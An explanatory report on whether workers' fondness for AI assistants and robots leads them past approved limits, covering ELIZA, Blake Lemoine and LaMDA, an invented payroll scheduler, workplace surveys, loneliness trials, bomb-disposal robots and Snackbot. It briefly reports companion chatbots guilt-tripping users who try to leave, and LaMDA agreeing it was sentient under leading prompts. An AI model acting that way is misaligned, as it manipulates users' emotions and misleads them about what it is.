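# How users' affection for AI tools at work pushes their use past the intended limits

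## What does it mean for affection to push an AI tool past its intended limits?

People who work with an AI tool every day sometimes grow fond of it. They give it a name, tell it about a bad week and make allowances when it gets something wrong. Some also give it tasks or data that nobody approved. IBM, which sells AI tools to businesses, expects some employees to become emotionally attached to their AI assistants, and warns that they may overshare personal information or fall more easily for social engineering (tricking a person into giving away access). IBM's warning is a prediction, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It is harder to establish whether fondness causes the unapproved use or only occurs alongside it, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as fondness and as a limit.

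In this report, the vendor is the company that makes or sells the tool. The deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, usually the employer. The end user is the person who works with it day to day. Most of the tools discussed are enterprise assistants, which an employer provides for work tasks. Some of these are agents, which take actions such as sending messages or editing files as well as answering questions. Companion chatbots, by contrast, are products that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support.

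### Four layers of limits

A deployment boundary is a limit the vendor or deployer sets on what an AI tool is for, who may use it, what it may access, or how it should behave. These limits have four layers: the vendor's stated purpose and usage policy, the deployer's own rules, the tool's permissions, and its character.

Suppose a vendor sells a tool for summarising meetings, and its usage policy forbids customers to use the summaries to decide whom to dismiss. (EU law also gives "intended purpose" a technical meaning, tied to what the provider says the system is for.) A hospital buys the tool and adds its own rule that staff may not record conversations with patients. The hospital's IT department lets the tool read the calendar but not open the personnel folder. The designers have given the tool a courteous, slightly dull character that does not flirt or claim to be lonely.

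Software enforces permissions, unlike the other limits, and this makes them a poor guide to what anyone approved. An administrator can give a tool access that the employer's rules forbid, but the limit still applies. Sometimes an employer instead reviews a new use, approves it and changes the rules, which moves the limit without anyone having crossed it. Drift of use is the gradual movement of everyday practice away from the approved use, without anyone deciding to change the rules.

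Character is also an unusual limit because the model's output can cross it, whereas it is usually a person who crosses a limit. This sometimes happens because of how the person has been talking to the model, though the person may have broken no rule.

### Liking a tool, trusting it and thinking it has feelings

Writers on this subject often slide between five ideas that come apart quite easily.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A warehouse worker who swears at a scanner because it "has it in for him" is anthropomorphising it, though he neither likes nor trusts it.

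Affection for a tool means liking or caring about it, beyond finding it useful. A translator can be fond of an old program for its odd phrasing while still checking every line and never thinking the program has a mind.

Attachment is a lasting emotional bond. Someone attached to a tool seeks it out for comfort and is distressed at losing it. A night porter might open the same chatbot after every shift and feel bereft during an outage, even though he thinks its advice is poor. Attachment without affection is harder to imagine, though people do miss habits they had stopped enjoying.

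Trusting a tool means expecting it to get things right when something is at stake. A bilingual lawyer may trust a translation tool completely, yet have no feelings about it and never need it.

Reliance means acting on the tool's output or leaving work to it. A clerk relies on a booking bot if her employer has closed every other way of booking leave, even if she dislikes the bot and doubts its arithmetic.

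*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the field by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), makes two further distinctions that matter for reading the evidence. First, it divides mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities, into agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure). A worker can credit an assistant with brilliant planning while being sure that it feels nothing. Second, it separates anthropomorphic design, such as a name, a voice or a chatty first person, from anthropomorphism, the human qualities that users attribute to the product. Researchers who give a chatbot a name in an experiment have changed its design, but they still have to find out whether anyone attributed feelings to it and, separately, whether anyone liked it.

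### The secretary who wanted privacy

The oldest story in this area is about a person who confided in a program and crossed no limit whatever.

According to IEEE Spectrum, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school that mostly repeats patients' words back to them. The program searched each typed sentence for key words. Each key word had patterns for taking the sentence apart (decomposition rules) and rules for building a reply from the pieces (reassembly rules). When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program replied, "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". If it found no key word, it printed a remark with no content or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

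Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked permission to try it. She knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences, she turned and asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In a recorded retelling that the podcast 99% Invisible broadcast, Weizenbaum instead says that he asked her to his office and sat her down at the keyboard. In both versions, he was content for her to use the program.

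Users' affection for ELIZA did not push it past its intended limits at any of the layers. Weizenbaum was in effect both vendor and deployer, and he wrote that ELIZA performs best when people are told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, so users who confided in it were using it as invited. It had no files to open, and he complained that it could do very little except generate plausible responses. It also stayed in character as a therapist.

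The story is also weaker evidence of the secretary's feelings than its fame suggests. In 1967 Weizenbaum told it to show how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. By his 1976 book, which Berry and Ciston (2024) quote, he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". But a person may want her boss out of the room while she types something private, whatever she is typing into. Nobody measured affection, and she held no false belief about what ELIZA was. Delusion explains her request no better than what Freire and colleagues call sociomorphing, in which people respond socially to things they do not anthropomorphise.

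The record is also flawed. Berry and Ciston point out that later writers often merge the secretary with the "young lady" of ELIZA's most famous published dialogue. Archive copies indicate that someone tidied that dialogue before publication. For a time, their team wondered whether both women were composites, but in August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of the secretary's name. IBM retells the anecdote to warn employers about emotional attachment at work, but it is too weak as evidence to support that warning.

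### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In the autumn of 2021 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA, the company's unreleased system for building chatbots. Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine had signed up to test it for discriminatory or hateful speech. All the testing was part of his job, including his deliberate attempts to push the limits on which characters LaMDA could play. LaMDA was not allowed to create a murderer's personality, for instance, and the closest Lemoine got was an actor who played a murderer on television.

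Then, in conversations about religion, Lemoine noticed that LaMDA was producing text about rights and personhood, and he pressed further. He came to believe that LaMDA was a person, a conclusion he said he had reached as a priest and not as a scientist. In April 2022 he sent executives a document titled *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), which contained a long interview with it and was headed "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know". In the interview he wonders whether he might be "just projecting or anthropomorphizing". Later in the same conversation he tells LaMDA, "I can promise you that I care", and promises to see that others treat it well.

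After Google looked into his claims and rejected them, Lemoine took them outside the company. He invited a lawyer to his home to talk with LaMDA, and told Wired that LaMDA had asked for one, according to *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022). He spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and he had Tiku over to try the system. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy. Before losing access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 people, calling LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asking them to take care of it in his absence. The following Saturday he published the transcripts on Medium (Euronews, 2022). Google confirmed in July that it had dismissed him, saying he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies" (CNN, 2022).

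So the limit he crossed was one of the deployer's own rules, on confidentiality, and Google did not give his belief as its reason. His tweet about the publication, which the magazine Dazed reproduced, shows how the two are linked. He wrote that Google might call it sharing proprietary property, but he called it "sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers". The confidentiality rule seems misplaced to someone who sees the AI as a coworker rather than a product.

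By his own account, this was partly affection. But he also believed LaMDA was a person and had a whistleblower's political concerns, telling Tiku that perhaps people at Google should not be making all the choices about such technology. Someone convinced that LaMDA was a person might have done the same without liking it, and someone who adored it but thought it was autocomplete probably would not have called a lawyer. The case is therefore better evidence that anthropomorphism can push someone past a limit than that affection can.

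LaMDA's own output also varied. It opened the March interview by describing itself as a "knowledgeable, friendly and always helpful automatic language model". Lemoine soon told it that he assumed it wanted more people to know it was sentient, and it agreed. When Tiku asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it replied that it didn't and that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine attributed this to her never having treated it like a person. She tried again, phrasing things as he advised, and the conversation flowed. These were two attempts by one journalist, but they illustrate how a tool's character may depend on how the user addresses it.

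### A payroll team and its scheduler

Most workplaces will never see a case like Lemoine's, so the following invented example is deliberately ordinary. Four payroll clerks at a furniture company have an assistant that their employer bought for scheduling meetings and shifts.

1. The clerks name it Pip. This crosses nothing, unless the employer has a rule about names. Fondness would explain it, and so would the fact that "Pip" is quicker to say than "the scheduling assistant".

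2. One of them starts confiding in Pip. She types that she is exhausted, and that a colleague keeps missing Mondays because of his divorce. The use has now left the vendor's stated purpose, and the detail about the colleague breaks the employer's rule on personal data. If the replies turn tender, the character layer has gone too. Convenience explains part of this, since a scheduler may well produce a better rota if it has the reason for an absence. It does not explain the exhaustion so easily. Many companies store and analyse such chats, IBM notes, and so end up holding sensitive information that they would rather not handle. Scientific American has raised a related worry about companion chatbots, that people ranting to them about work may leak secrets without meaning to.

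3. Pip double-books the monthly payroll deadline, and the clerks let it go. "He's having a bad week." The employer requires staff to log such errors, so a deployer's rule has given way. But the form takes ten minutes and correcting the booking takes one, and plenty of people would skip the form for a tool they couldn't stand.

4. In a busy month the team leader, who has administrator rights, gives Pip access to the salary files so that it can plan overtime by cost. That crosses the permissions the employer had approved, its rule on salary data and the vendor's stated purpose, all in one click. It also saves an afternoon of copying figures, which would be reason enough for a team leader with no feelings about Pip at all.

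Convenience could also explain every step, and that explanation is strongest for the last one, where the most is at stake. The order of events proves little, because a team that names its scheduler in March and gives it access to the salary files in June may have had separate reasons for each. To separate the two explanations, suppose the company offered the clerks a nameless scheduler that did the same work equally well. Affection influenced their decision if they would hesitate to give this one access to the salary files when they had not hesitated with Pip, but not if they would do it just as readily.

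### The links that the claim needs

Affection pushes an AI tool past its intended limits only if it changes what someone does, the changed behavior crosses a limit, and the crossing persists or spreads.

Indulgence occurs when fondness for a tool leads someone to exempt it from a limit or a check, or to use it beyond its purpose. It is difficult to show that fondness is the cause, because people tend to like tools that work well and would give those tools more to do even without liking them. Good evidence therefore has to hold usefulness steady while liking varies. Fondness might even have the opposite effect. Someone fond of Pip could keep it away from the salary files for fear that it would botch them and the company would take the tool away.

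Affection can push an AI tool past its intended limits only if somebody set a limit. The secretary's story doesn't qualify because, whatever she felt, Weizenbaum had invited the use. Many odd uses of AI at work may not qualify either, because the company never said what the tool was not for.

Lemoine's case lacks persistence. Google cut off his account, no one answered his message to the mailing list, and within seven weeks he no longer worked there. The payroll team's arrangement could last, with the permission left on after the busy month ends. A new clerk might learn in her first week that Pip does the overtime, and the team across the corridor might ask for the same arrangement. By then affection may no longer play a part, because the new clerk did not choose the name and need not care for Pip at all.

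## Why do people grow fond of AI tools at work, and how common is it?

Researchers have three main explanations for why someone might grow fond of a tool like the payroll clerks' scheduler. One covers why people see a mind in a machine, another why they are polite to it, and the third why they come to need it. Researchers didn't develop any of these for office software, so applying them there takes some guesswork.

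### Seeing a mind in a machine

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why lonely or confused people seem to do it more.

The first is what they called elicited agent knowledge. Most people know much more about people than about how language models work, so when something unfamiliar produces sentences, they first guess that it is like a person. They correct that guess only if they have a better explanation and the energy to use it. A chat assistant that writes "I" and apologises makes it easier to guess that it is like a person. An engineer who builds such models has another explanation, but she may not use it when she is tired.

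The second driver is effectance motivation, the wish to predict and control one's surroundings. Treating a thing as if it had wants is an easy way to predict what it will do. A clerk who says that Pip "hates" the last week of the month has a usable rule for when to check the bookings. Waytz and colleagues reported in 2010 that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to credit them with minds. If that applies to AI assistants too, an erratic tool may seem more human than a dependable one.

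The third driver is sociality motivation, the need for company. People who lack company look for it in less likely places, so the theory predicts that lonely people will anthropomorphise more.

The theory concerns anthropomorphism and leaves open why people grow fond of the things they anthropomorphize. With commercial assistants, it is probably because they are courteous and patient at any hour, and something that seems to have a friendly mind is easy to like. Epley and his co-authors did not test this inference from their theory.

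### Manners without belief

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon thought people could treat computers socially without seeing a mind in them. Their *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) reviews a decade of experiments in which they and others tested findings about how people treat each other by replacing one of the people with a computer.

In the politeness experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. The experimenters then asked participants to rate the teaching, some on the same computer, some on another computer and some on paper. Those who used the same computer gave kinder ratings, much as people do when they judge someone face to face. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied doing this.

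A second experiment is more directly relevant to indulgence. Participants first worked with a computer that was either helpful or unhelpful, and then could do a tedious job for a computer. They did more of it for a machine that had just helped them than for a different machine. The experimenters did not need to make participants fond of the computer for them to return its favour.

Nass and Moon attributed people's social treatment of computers to mindlessness, meaning that a few cues set off a social habit before any reflection. These cues include words on a screen and a machine doing a job that a person used to do. They declined to call this anthropomorphism because the participants sincerely believed that computers were not people. The habit may fade as a technology grows familiar. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023 and found that people no longer treated a desktop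 computer this way. She suggested that the effect may hold only for newer technology, which would include chatbots for now.

A worker might therefore thank an assistant or do it a favor without believing it has a mind or feeling any affection for it. But people can also feel strongly about an AI without believing it has a mind. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), users of companion and general chatbots formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Weizenbaum's secretary similarly knew that ELIZA was a program.

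### Attachment and caregiving

Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard Business School, draws on attachment theory in his May 2026 working paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Psychologists first developed the theory to describe the bond between infants and their caregivers. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the HBS AI Institute, sets out the paper's argument.

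In attachment theory, an attachment has four markers. The person wants to stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), goes to it for comfort under stress (safe haven), feels secure enough because of it to get on with the rest of life (secure base), and suffers when it is lost or unavailable (separation distress). De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show evidence of all four. In one study of 14 users of the companion app Replika, people had made the chatbot part of their lunch breaks or bedtime routine, sometimes using it for hours.

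He calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that normally come separately. A celebrity cannot answer a fan, and a friend is sometimes busy or cross, but a companion chatbot answers at once, consistently affirms the user and is unlikely to reject them. The relationship can be described as mutual because the chatbot replies, but *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond as one-way. Both descriptions can be true if the user and chatbot respond to each other but only the user is attached.

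The more unusual part of the paper is about caregiving. Companion chatbots present themselves as having feelings, so users may come to feel responsible for those feelings. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used manipulative tactics, such as making users feel guilty, when users signalled that they were about to leave. A vendor selling to employers has less to gain from making workers feel guilty about closing a chat, though one that charges by usage would gain something.

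A form of caregiving also occurs at work without any manipulation. Gkinko and Elbanna (2022) studied employees' emotions towards a corporate chatbot over several years. According to *When AI Gets Personal*, they found feelings of connection that included empathy, forgiveness, compassion and kindness. Employees saw the chatbot as still learning, felt responsible for its development, and were more willing to tolerate its errors. This is closer to affection than most of the evidence in this area, and it links the affection to leniency. The study also found contentment, amusement and frustration, and some frustrated employees stopped using the chatbot. Because the study was qualitative, it cannot establish what share of the workforce felt affection for the chatbot, or whether the same people would have been just as lenient with a program they felt no affection for but believed was improving.

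De Freitas's conclusions don't apply directly to enterprise assistants. In one of the studies he cites, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Office tools are much more like that assistant than like Replika.

### Is it attachment?

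*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that disputes even the evidence about AI companions. Onour Impram, a clinical psychologist at Marmara University in Istanbul, and colleagues reviewed 12 original studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

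The reviewers use the same four criteria as De Freitas but disagree about how much evidence is enough. De Freitas finds signs of each criterion somewhere in the literature. The reviewers ask what each study measured, and they distinguish attachment from liking, frequent use, companionship, anthropomorphism and the sense that someone is there. In one of their 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This is good evidence of perceived support, but it does not establish that the students used Replika as a secure base or would have been distressed without it.

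A set of studies can also find every marker of attachment even though no single participant is attached, if the people who use a chatbot for comfort are not the ones who miss it. A study would have to measure all four functions in the same users over time to settle this.

The review has weaknesses too. The reviewers searched for work from 2010 to 2025, but the record-level logs of their first search were lost, so they later checked every included study against published records, dropping two sources and adding one they had overlooked. They describe the resulting set as non-exhaustive, and two of its 12 studies were preprints. The review can fairly conclude that attachment is unproven, but it gives little reason to think attachment is absent, so an intermediate position seems sensible. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, which considers the question from the psychology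 of relationships, accepts that a chatbot's replies can generate feelings of connection but finds limits to the functions a chatbot can serve.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes addiction to escapist roleplays, "pseudosocial companions" and "epistemic rabbit holes". UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that some people are developing addictive patterns that affect their daily lives, and that the design of chatbots may be partly to blame. Impram and colleagues define addiction as losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not by itself meet that definition. Of the three types, only the companion type plainly involves something like affection, as a person can get absorbed in asking a chatbot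 questions without having any feelings about it.

This dispute matters less for limits at work than one might expect, because a clerk can indulge a tool just by liking it, without using it as a secure base. Attachment matters more when the tool changes or goes away. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports grief among some users after a companion's personality update. Attachment may also help predict who is vulnerable. Dolan mentions a study in which people who worry about rejection in their human relationships reported both stronger emotional attachment to conversational AI and more problematic use of it, particularly if they saw the AI as humanlike. The study found an association, but doesn't show which came first.

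### What 1,545 knowledge workers reported

The most useful survey of fondness for AI at work appears in the May–June 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article "Employees are relying on AI for personal support. That's risky." Constance Noonan Hadley, an organisational psychologist at Boston University, and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand surveyed 1,545 US knowledge workers. All of them already used AI regularly, so the percentages describe regular AI users and not the whole workforce.

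To find out what workers got from AI, Hadley and Wright adapted the Relationship Functions Inventory, a questionnaire about what human colleagues do for one another. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'* gives the results:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one form of personal or social support from AI | 74% |
| Career development advice | 64% |
| Personal growth and skill-building | 54% |
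| Friendship and enjoyment | 50% |
| Emotional support and coping with stress | 35% |
| Using polite terms such as "please" and "thank you" | 78% |
| Describing AI with a human analogy | 28% |
| Feeling highly or moderately lonely at work | 52% |

The 74% figure tends to be quoted most and needs the most careful reading, because it includes anyone who asked AI for career advice, which people also get from books. The 35% who used AI for emotional support come closest to confiding in it. The 50% for "friendship and enjoyment" might be better evidence of fondness if the category did not combine having a friend with having fun. One HR employee did tell the researchers, "AI is my best friend in my work". But the inventory measures the functions that a colleague or a tool performs, and a person can benefit from all of them without caring for whatever provides them.

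The human analogies are better evidence of anthropomorphism, but the same caution applies to treating them as evidence of affection. They included "friend" and "teammate", but also "personal assistant", which is roughly how these tools are marketed.

Saying "please" is even weaker evidence. Nass and Moon's participants were polite to machines that they had just started using and did not believe were people. Many adults type "please" out of habit after decades of writing emails, and some think it gets better answers. In the survey, 78% of respondents were polite and only 28% used a human analogy, so at least half of all respondents said "please" or "thank you" to something they didn't describe with a human analogy.

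Because 78% of these workers are polite to their AI tool, learning that a worker says "please" can raise the chance that she is fond of it by a factor of at most 1.28, whatever the true share of fond workers is. This follows from Bayes' rule, by which the chance of fondness given politeness is at most the original chance divided by 0.78. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the workers are fond of the tool and all of them are polite to it. Nearly three quarters of the other workers must then be polite too, to bring the total to 78%, and a "please" raises the chance of fondness from 20% to about 26%. The swap imagined for Pip would give better evidence if the clerks became curter with the replacement.

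Another survey's result is more startling and deserves more suspicion. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, found in 2025 that 64% of workers who said AI was making them more productive also said they had a better relationship with it than with their coworkers, according to Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025). That figure excludes workers who didn't say AI had made them more productive. The answer also depends on the coworkers, since someone who dislikes theirs could give it without being fond of AI.

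Employees' views of humanlike AI assistants also appear mixed. *A Literature Review on the Employees' Perspective on Anthropomorphism in Generative AI* (Staegemann, Haertel and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,251 records and found 18 relevant publications. From the employees' point of view, humanlike assistants were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and much depended on how the employer implemented them.

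### Loneliness as cause and effect

If people anthropomorphise partly because they lack company, lonely workers should be the most drawn to their AI tools. Just over half of Hadley and Wright's respondents were lonely at work. According to the CHRO Association's *Keeping the Human Connection in the Workplace in an AI World*, 16% scored high on the researchers' Work Loneliness Scale and 36% scored medium. Only 12% of respondents said that using AI made them feel less lonely.

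The survey had no comparison group of workers who don't use AI, so it can't establish whether AI contributed to loneliness. Hadley told Canadian HR Reporter that the data do not indicate that talking with AI makes people lonelier in general. Lonely employees were also significantly more pessimistic about AI and more likely to fear that it would worsen or replace their jobs. This finding doesn't support the idea that lonely workers are naturally inclined to like AI, though a person may resent AI as a policy and still like the assistant she uses.

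Tang, Koopman and colleagues, in *No Person Is an Island* (2023), studied whether AI use leads to loneliness, rather than the reverse. They ran four studies with a total of 794 employees. The main measures covered how much people worked with AI, how lonely they felt, and how much they wanted contact with other people, but not their affection for AI.

The first study followed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company over three weeks in 2021. Engineers reported their use of AI in the first week and their loneliness and need for affiliation (the wish for social contact) in the second. In the third week, a coworker rated how helpful each engineer had been, and a family member who lived with them reported on their drinking and insomnia. Engineers who worked with AI more often reported more loneliness and a greater need for affiliation. Those with a greater need for affiliation were rated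 as more helpful, while lonelier engineers drank more and slept worse.

In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned consultants at an Indonesian property company to use AI either as much as possible for three working days or not at all. Among the 120 who finished, the AI group scored about two points higher on both loneliness and need for affiliation. Loneliness was again linked to insomnia, but this time not to drinking at a statistically significant level.

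The third study was an online simulation in which 214 US workers advised a lemonade stand on its recipe, location and prices, with or without an AI that spoke in a synthetic voice. Those with the AI again reported more loneliness and a greater need for affiliation, though here the researchers could ask only what participants intended to do later that day. The fourth study took place at a Malaysian technology services company.

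The finding about helping colleagues is weaker than it sounds. In both field studies, the overall correlation between AI use and helping was small and not statistically significant (0.10 among the engineers and 0.12 among the consultants). The authors claim an indirect link, in which AI use goes with a greater need for affiliation, and that need goes with helping. This link could exist even if AI use does little for helping overall. The authors also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of talking to an AI from that of not talking to colleagues.

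These tools were also quite different from current assistants. The consultants' AI matched customers with properties and estimated prices, and the authors supposed that AI systems mostly interact with everyone in the same way. An assistant that remembers a worker's divorce and asks how the hearing went might satisfy some of the need that the older software did not.

In a trial from November 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They used software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and was still less lonely two weeks after the trial ended. People in the two-week group also saw more people in person,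 and some said they had asked friends, family members or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The researchers found no significant change in participants' emotional state or in the time they spent working.

Both experiments suggest that AI displaces human contact, but their effects differ greatly in size. The consultants' difference in loneliness after three days was about 1.2 standard deviations, roughly twelve times what Zhao and colleagues found after two weeks. The consultants knew what the researchers had told them to do, and a ban on AI during a three-day study may feel quite unlike ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues' trial is newer and larger, and is a better guide for today's tools. However, its participants had to be willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, and anyone deeply attached to a chatbot would presumably have declined.

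AI use may make workers lonely, loneliness may lead them to see the AI as a companion, and they may then use it more, but none of these studies followed the same workers through all three steps. The link from AI use to loneliness has some experimental support. The link from loneliness to seeing the AI as a companion comes from Epley's theory and older research on gadgets. Tang and colleagues proposed instead that the need for contact would lead people to seek out their coworkers rather than the AI.

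### Why surveys and usage logs disagree

Emotional use of AI appears much more common in surveys than in records of what people type. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help. That is close to Hadley and Wright's 35% for emotional support at work.

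OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, sorted about 1.1 million conversations by topic. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance and 23.9% for writing. In June 2025 Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with its model Claude as "affective", meaning they were motivated by an emotional or psychological need. The category included relationship advice, coaching and companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Most recently, Zhao and colleagues found relationships or personal reflection in 3.2% of the conversations they collected from participants.

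These numbers don't contradict the surveys, which count people rather than conversations. If every worker in the country had 200 conversations a month with an assistant and used one of them to talk through a row with a manager, 100% of workers would count in a survey as using AI for emotional support, but those conversations would make up only 0.5% of the logs.

Sorting by topic also misses emotion that comes up during a task. Someone who asks for help with a tense email may spend three messages complaining about its recipient, and a classifier could reasonably label the whole exchange as writing. UC Today's *Employees Are Forming Relationships With AI Agents at Work* quotes a warning from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that people can unintentionally form relationships with ordinary assistants through productivity work. If so, the conversations that matter most for workplaces may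 be the ones logged as work.

Emotional conversations don't measure affection either. A distressed person may confide in a chatbot she doesn't especially like because no one else is available at three in the morning, while a programmer devoted to his coding assistant may never mention a feeling to it. Counting hours doesn't help much. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use may casually enjoy the AI or may give it a central role in managing their emotions.

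The vendors' figures also leave out the accounts that employers buy for their staff. OpenAI's sample came from its consumer plans, and Anthropic's from free and individual paid accounts. Some people were certainly using consumer accounts for their jobs, but most of the ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work. The share on enterprise accounts could well be lower, because staff know that their employer may read what they type. It could also be higher per person, if people talk to the tool because it is open in front of them for eight hours a day. An employer with access to its own logs could find out, but only by reading confidences that its staff did not mean it to see. Staff who heard about this would probably move those conversations to their personal accounts.

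## What did workers do with robots they had grown fond of?

Researchers can learn from surveys and chat logs what people think of a machine or type to it, but much less about what people do because they like it. That is easier to study with robots, which move around shared buildings, where researchers can film them and colleagues notice when someone treats one oddly. Some soldiers and office workers have also spent months with the same robot, long enough to grow fond of it.

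### Bomb-disposal robots

Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. An operator steers such a robot by remote control and watches through its cameras, so that nobody has to walk up to the bomb. All 23 described the robot as a tool or a machine, but many also gave theirs a name. One sergeant's team called its robot Elly, and he would coax it with "C'mon honey" while he took explosives apart. Another team slept in its truck for most of the week, with the robot in the aisle, and a junior soldier named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle with at night. (Carpenter changed the robots' nicknames to protect her interviewees, according to University of Washington Magazine.)

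Some workers mourned the robots they lost. A Navy team leader described feeling angry and somewhat melancholy about losing a robot, and relieved that the bomb had not hit a person, then added, "Poor little fella." Carpenter told Armstrong, in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, that some soldiers mentioned holding a funeral. The magazine also quotes a Reddit comment describing a burial with medals and a 21-gun salute, but that story does not come from Carpenter's interviews.

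Much of the mourning was also a joke. One airman told Carpenter, laughing, about a friend whose robot had blown up during an operation. The next day, a sign at the base had the friend's name on it and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" In the magazine's version, the operator himself puts a sign on the robot, which makes a joke at his expense sound more like grief.

Carpenter also asked about decisions, and her interviewees reported that danger to a robot did not affect what they chose to do with it. Elly's operator answered "yes and no". He would always send the robot before a person, and he doubted that he would miss a particular one, since the team had spares. But each robot had its quirks, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another's. This gave him a practical reason to spare a robot, which would apply equally to one he disliked.

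This much-cited case therefore doesn't show that fondness weakened a limit. The military uses these robots because, as one soldier put it, "they're expendable". Affection would defeat that purpose if it led operators to hold robots back, but they told Carpenter that they did not. Some of them did alter the robots, for instance by taping a tool to the claw, but they did this to get around technical limitations. Carpenter herself told Armstrong, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." That may be right, but it is a prediction that goes against what her interviewees reported.

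Their reports could still be wrong. A technician who held back a robot out of fondness would have exposed a teammate to a bomb, which is hard to admit in an interview or even to oneself. Many interviewees also said they set their emotions aside during a mission and dealt with them afterwards, so they may not have noticed feelings that influenced them at the time.

Fondness is also least likely to matter when the choice is between a robot and a human life. It might matter more when operators decide which of two robots to send, or how soon to fetch one that is stuck. An Army team leader told Carpenter that robots sometimes lost their connection or got tangled, and that someone might then have to walk out and recover them. If operators went sooner for a robot they had named than for a spare, they would be taking a risk for its sake. Researchers might find such a pattern in mission records, but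 probably not in interviews.

Not everyone felt affection for the robots. Another soldier said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was "anger and frustration", because it kept losing contact and sometimes spun in circles. Others thought of the robot as an extension of their own hands, and caring about it in that way is not quite the same as being fond of a colleague. Carpenter did not measure affection on a scale, and she describes her findings as indicating "relationships, not empirical certainties".

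### Excuses for Snackbot

In *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (2012), Lee, Kiesler and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University could compare what people said about a robot with recordings of how they treated it. The robot, Snackbot, was four and a half feet tall, moved on wheels and delivered snacks on one floor of a university building. Between February and June 2011, 21 staff members, graduate students and researchers each had the service for up to two months. They ordered on a website, and the robot came to their doors on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons.

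Each participant had about nine conversations with the robot, lasting a little over a minute on average. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines from a script, which the researchers had modelled on how a hot dog vendor chats with regular customers. Participants wondered how autonomous the robot was, but none thought they were talking to its operator. All but one reported liking the robot and the service.

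Workers changed their behaviour for Snackbot in small ways. One participant ran out of a meeting with her boss when she heard the robot in the corridor. Another sometimes came to campus only because a snack was due, and chatted with the robot even when cranky because they felt bad about grabbing the food and leaving. A third, who had heard the robot apologise for its breakdowns, put a flashlight battery on its tray as a gift.

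Workers also made excuses for Snackbot. When one man complained that it was slow, his officemate replied, "Hey, it's Monday." The invented payroll clerks excused Pip's double booking in much the same way, but they also skipped an error report, which nobody at the university did.

Some of this leniency came from the influence of colleagues rather than a worker's own fondness for the robot. When Snackbot asked one participant where it should take visitors on a tour, the participant replied that someone would probably program that. An officemate said this had made Snackbot feel bad, and the participant apologised to it on its next visit. The participant told the interviewer that "Snackbot doesn't have feelings", and explained that the relationship was partly with the other people watching. Another participant became politer after overhearing how nicely a colleague spoke to the robot. A few fond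 people can apparently set a standard of manners that others follow to avoid seeming rude.

Workers' politeness toward the robot could make it harder for them to collect their snacks. Snackbot sometimes froze in the middle of a delivery, and one man found it awkward to take his own cookie because colleagues would ask why he was stealing from the robot.

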